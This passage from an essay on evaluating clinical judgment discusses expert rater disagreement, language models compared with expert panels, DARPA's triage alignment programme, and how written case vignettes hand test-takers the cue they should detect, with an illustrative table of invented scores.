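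### When the experts disagree

Dick, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying novel indicators of non-technical skills derived from operative video annotation*, show how large such differences can be. They asked whether video of the inside of the patient reveals how well a surgeon makes decisions and keeps track of the situation. They cut a silent five-minute segment from each of 40 YouTube videos of appendix operations. Twelve experts with an average of 22.5 years of clinical experience rated the segments. All belonged to a faculty that teaches the rating scale used, and had extra training for the study.

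Three raters scored each segment. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when their ratings have nothing in common. It ranged from −0.48 to 0.65 across the four groups of raters. About 40 per cent of the variation in the ratings came from differences between the raters.

Dick and colleagues also had a surgeon label every event in the full videos, using stages of the operation from an earlier CTA. An equation with five of these measurements accounted for 39.6 per cent of the variation in the average ratings, a correlation of about 0.63. The reliability of the ratings limits how high this correlation could be. If an average rating has a reliability of 0.65, a second panel of the same quality would correlate with the first at only 0.65, and even a system that knew the surgeon's true skill would reach only √0.65,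 or 0.81. In the group with a negative correlation, there was hardly anything stable to predict.

The 0.63 is probably too high, because the researchers used the same 40 videos to choose the five measurements from a larger set and to test the equation. The equation links dropping things more often to better ratings. Dick and colleagues suggest that recovering from a mistake gives raters more evidence of skill. That is possible, but with so few videos the link could easily be chance.

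The experts may have disagreed because the videos had no sound and did not show the team, so a rater who saw the surgeon pause had to guess why. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) offers a similar example from counselling. Experts rated sessions in which an AI played both counsellor and client. A single expert's ratings had a reliability of only 0.03 for how well the counsellor dealt with a client's arguments against changing. The simulated clients hardly ever resisted, so the experts had almost nothing to rate. Before attributing low reliability to the experts, a builder should check that the material contains what they are asked to judge.

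On four other scales, a single expert's reliability was between 0.20 and 0.26. The average of nine such experts' ratings would have a reliability of about 0.69 to 0.76, according to the formula for averaging repeated ratings. Nine opinions on each case are expensive, but a test with one opinion per case would be mostly noise.

Dropping the cases on which experts disagree gives cleaner labels. *Artificial intelligence for phase recognition in complex laparoscopic cholecystectomy* excluded 77 of 448 videos because the two surgeons who labelled the stages of each operation agreed on less than 80 per cent of the frames. But if surgeons disagree most about messy operations, a system will look better on the remaining videos than it would in a hospital. The paper analysed the excluded videos separately, which is a good solution.

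An AI system can agree with an expert panel more closely than other experts do. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a group of language models scored diagnoses, and their scores had a correlation of 0.68 with those of the main expert panels, compared with 0.40 for a second human panel. But the second panel scored only 30 cases, while the models scored 300 diagnoses, and the models were only slightly ahead on weighted kappa, another measure of agreement, at 0.44 to 0.41. Their advantage may be partly due to consistency, which also helped Goldberg's equations outperform the psychologists whose judgments they modeled.

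A study of spinal surgery suggests caution about letting a model replace an expert panel, an option made more attractive by Hudon, Phan and colleagues (2025), who used AI to write script concordance tests in *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners*. In *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, İyigün, Dünki and colleagues found that language models ranked proposals in roughly the same order as an international panel but tended to endorse too many of them. The models couldn't reliably do the panel's main job, which is to separate the proposals that experts accept from the ones they dispute.

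### Triage without a right answer

Experts sometimes disagree because they have different priorities, and averaging their answers would then be a mistake. For example, if medics can treat only one of two casualties, one medic may choose the person most likely to die without help, and another the person most likely to survive with it. If a panel splits evenly, script concordance scoring gives full credit for either choice. A system that picked at random could then get full marks, even though none of the medics behaves that way.

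DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme called In the Moment in 2022 to deal with decisions like this. It started with triage by small military units and triage after mass-casualty disasters. The researchers try to identify the attributes that shape a trusted person's decisions, build a system that shares them, and measure how closely the system matches the person. The system is meant to match a particular person or group rather than an average.

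DARPA planned a test in which triage professionals would see decisions made by people and by algorithms, without being told which were which, and say which decision-maker they would be willing to delegate to. This is a fair test of whether professionals find the system acceptable, but they might prefer a decision-maker who shares their mistakes. Few medics have dealt with many mass casualty events or learned what happened to everyone they passed over, so most have had little of the practice and feedback that Kahneman and Klein think trustworthy intuition requires.

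### Cases that name the cue

Lubarsky and colleagues print a script concordance question about a 63-year-old woman with weakness on her left side. The student is considering a brain tumour that has spread from elsewhere, and the new finding is "Normal non-contrast CT head". Somebody has already judged the scan normal, so the student, or the language model, only has to work out what that implies. Similarly, if a question includes the phrase "capillary refill delayed", the test-taker doesn't have to recognise the delay.

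Many of the best-known medical results for AI come from written cases, in which someone has already gathered the information and put it into words. Joseph Alderman, an anaesthetist at the University of Birmingham, told the Science Media Centre that diagnosing from written information is "only a small part of the job most doctors do". Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that 21 models were better at reaching a diagnosis from comprehensive information than at listing possible diagnoses when information was missing.

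The Ego-EXTRA results give a rough idea of how much words can reveal. Ragusa and colleagues gave one model only the questions and possible answers, and it got 16.6 per cent right. When they added what the trainee and expert had said during the five-second clip, a text-only version of the model got 29.3 per cent. With the video and no transcript, the score was 33.1 per cent. A few seconds of talk therefore brought about three quarters of the improvement that the video did. (The first score is worse than guessing, so part of both improvements may have nothing to do with the task.)

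*Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic* tested three AI systems on the clinical data and chest X-rays of 120 patients. The systems agreed with the doctors' primary diagnosis in 47 to 63 per cent of cases, while the doctors' diagnosis agreed with a second, reference diagnosis in 91 per cent. The systems may have misread the X-rays, or read them correctly and drawn the wrong conclusion, and the agreement rates don't show which.

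A builder can separate these by testing the same cases in several versions. The scores below are invented.

| Version of the case | Score | What the system has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Text says that the colour returned slowly | 90% | Decide what slow refill means |
| Close-up video of the foot, with a question about the colour | 65% | Judge the refill, then decide what it means |
| Video of the whole examination, with no hint | 45% | Notice the refill, judge it and decide what it means |

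This system would lose 25 points because it can't judge the refill well and another 20 because it sometimes fails to notice the refill. Someone who tested it on only the first version would think it was nearly ready for use in a hospital.

Experts should also take all three versions, to check that the videos contain the cues they need. Ordinary video doesn't record some cues, such as temperature, and adding a sentence such as "the foot is cold" would name the cue again. To test whether a system can notice the cue itself, the builder needs a real foot or an iced mannequin, and a system with a temperature sensor.
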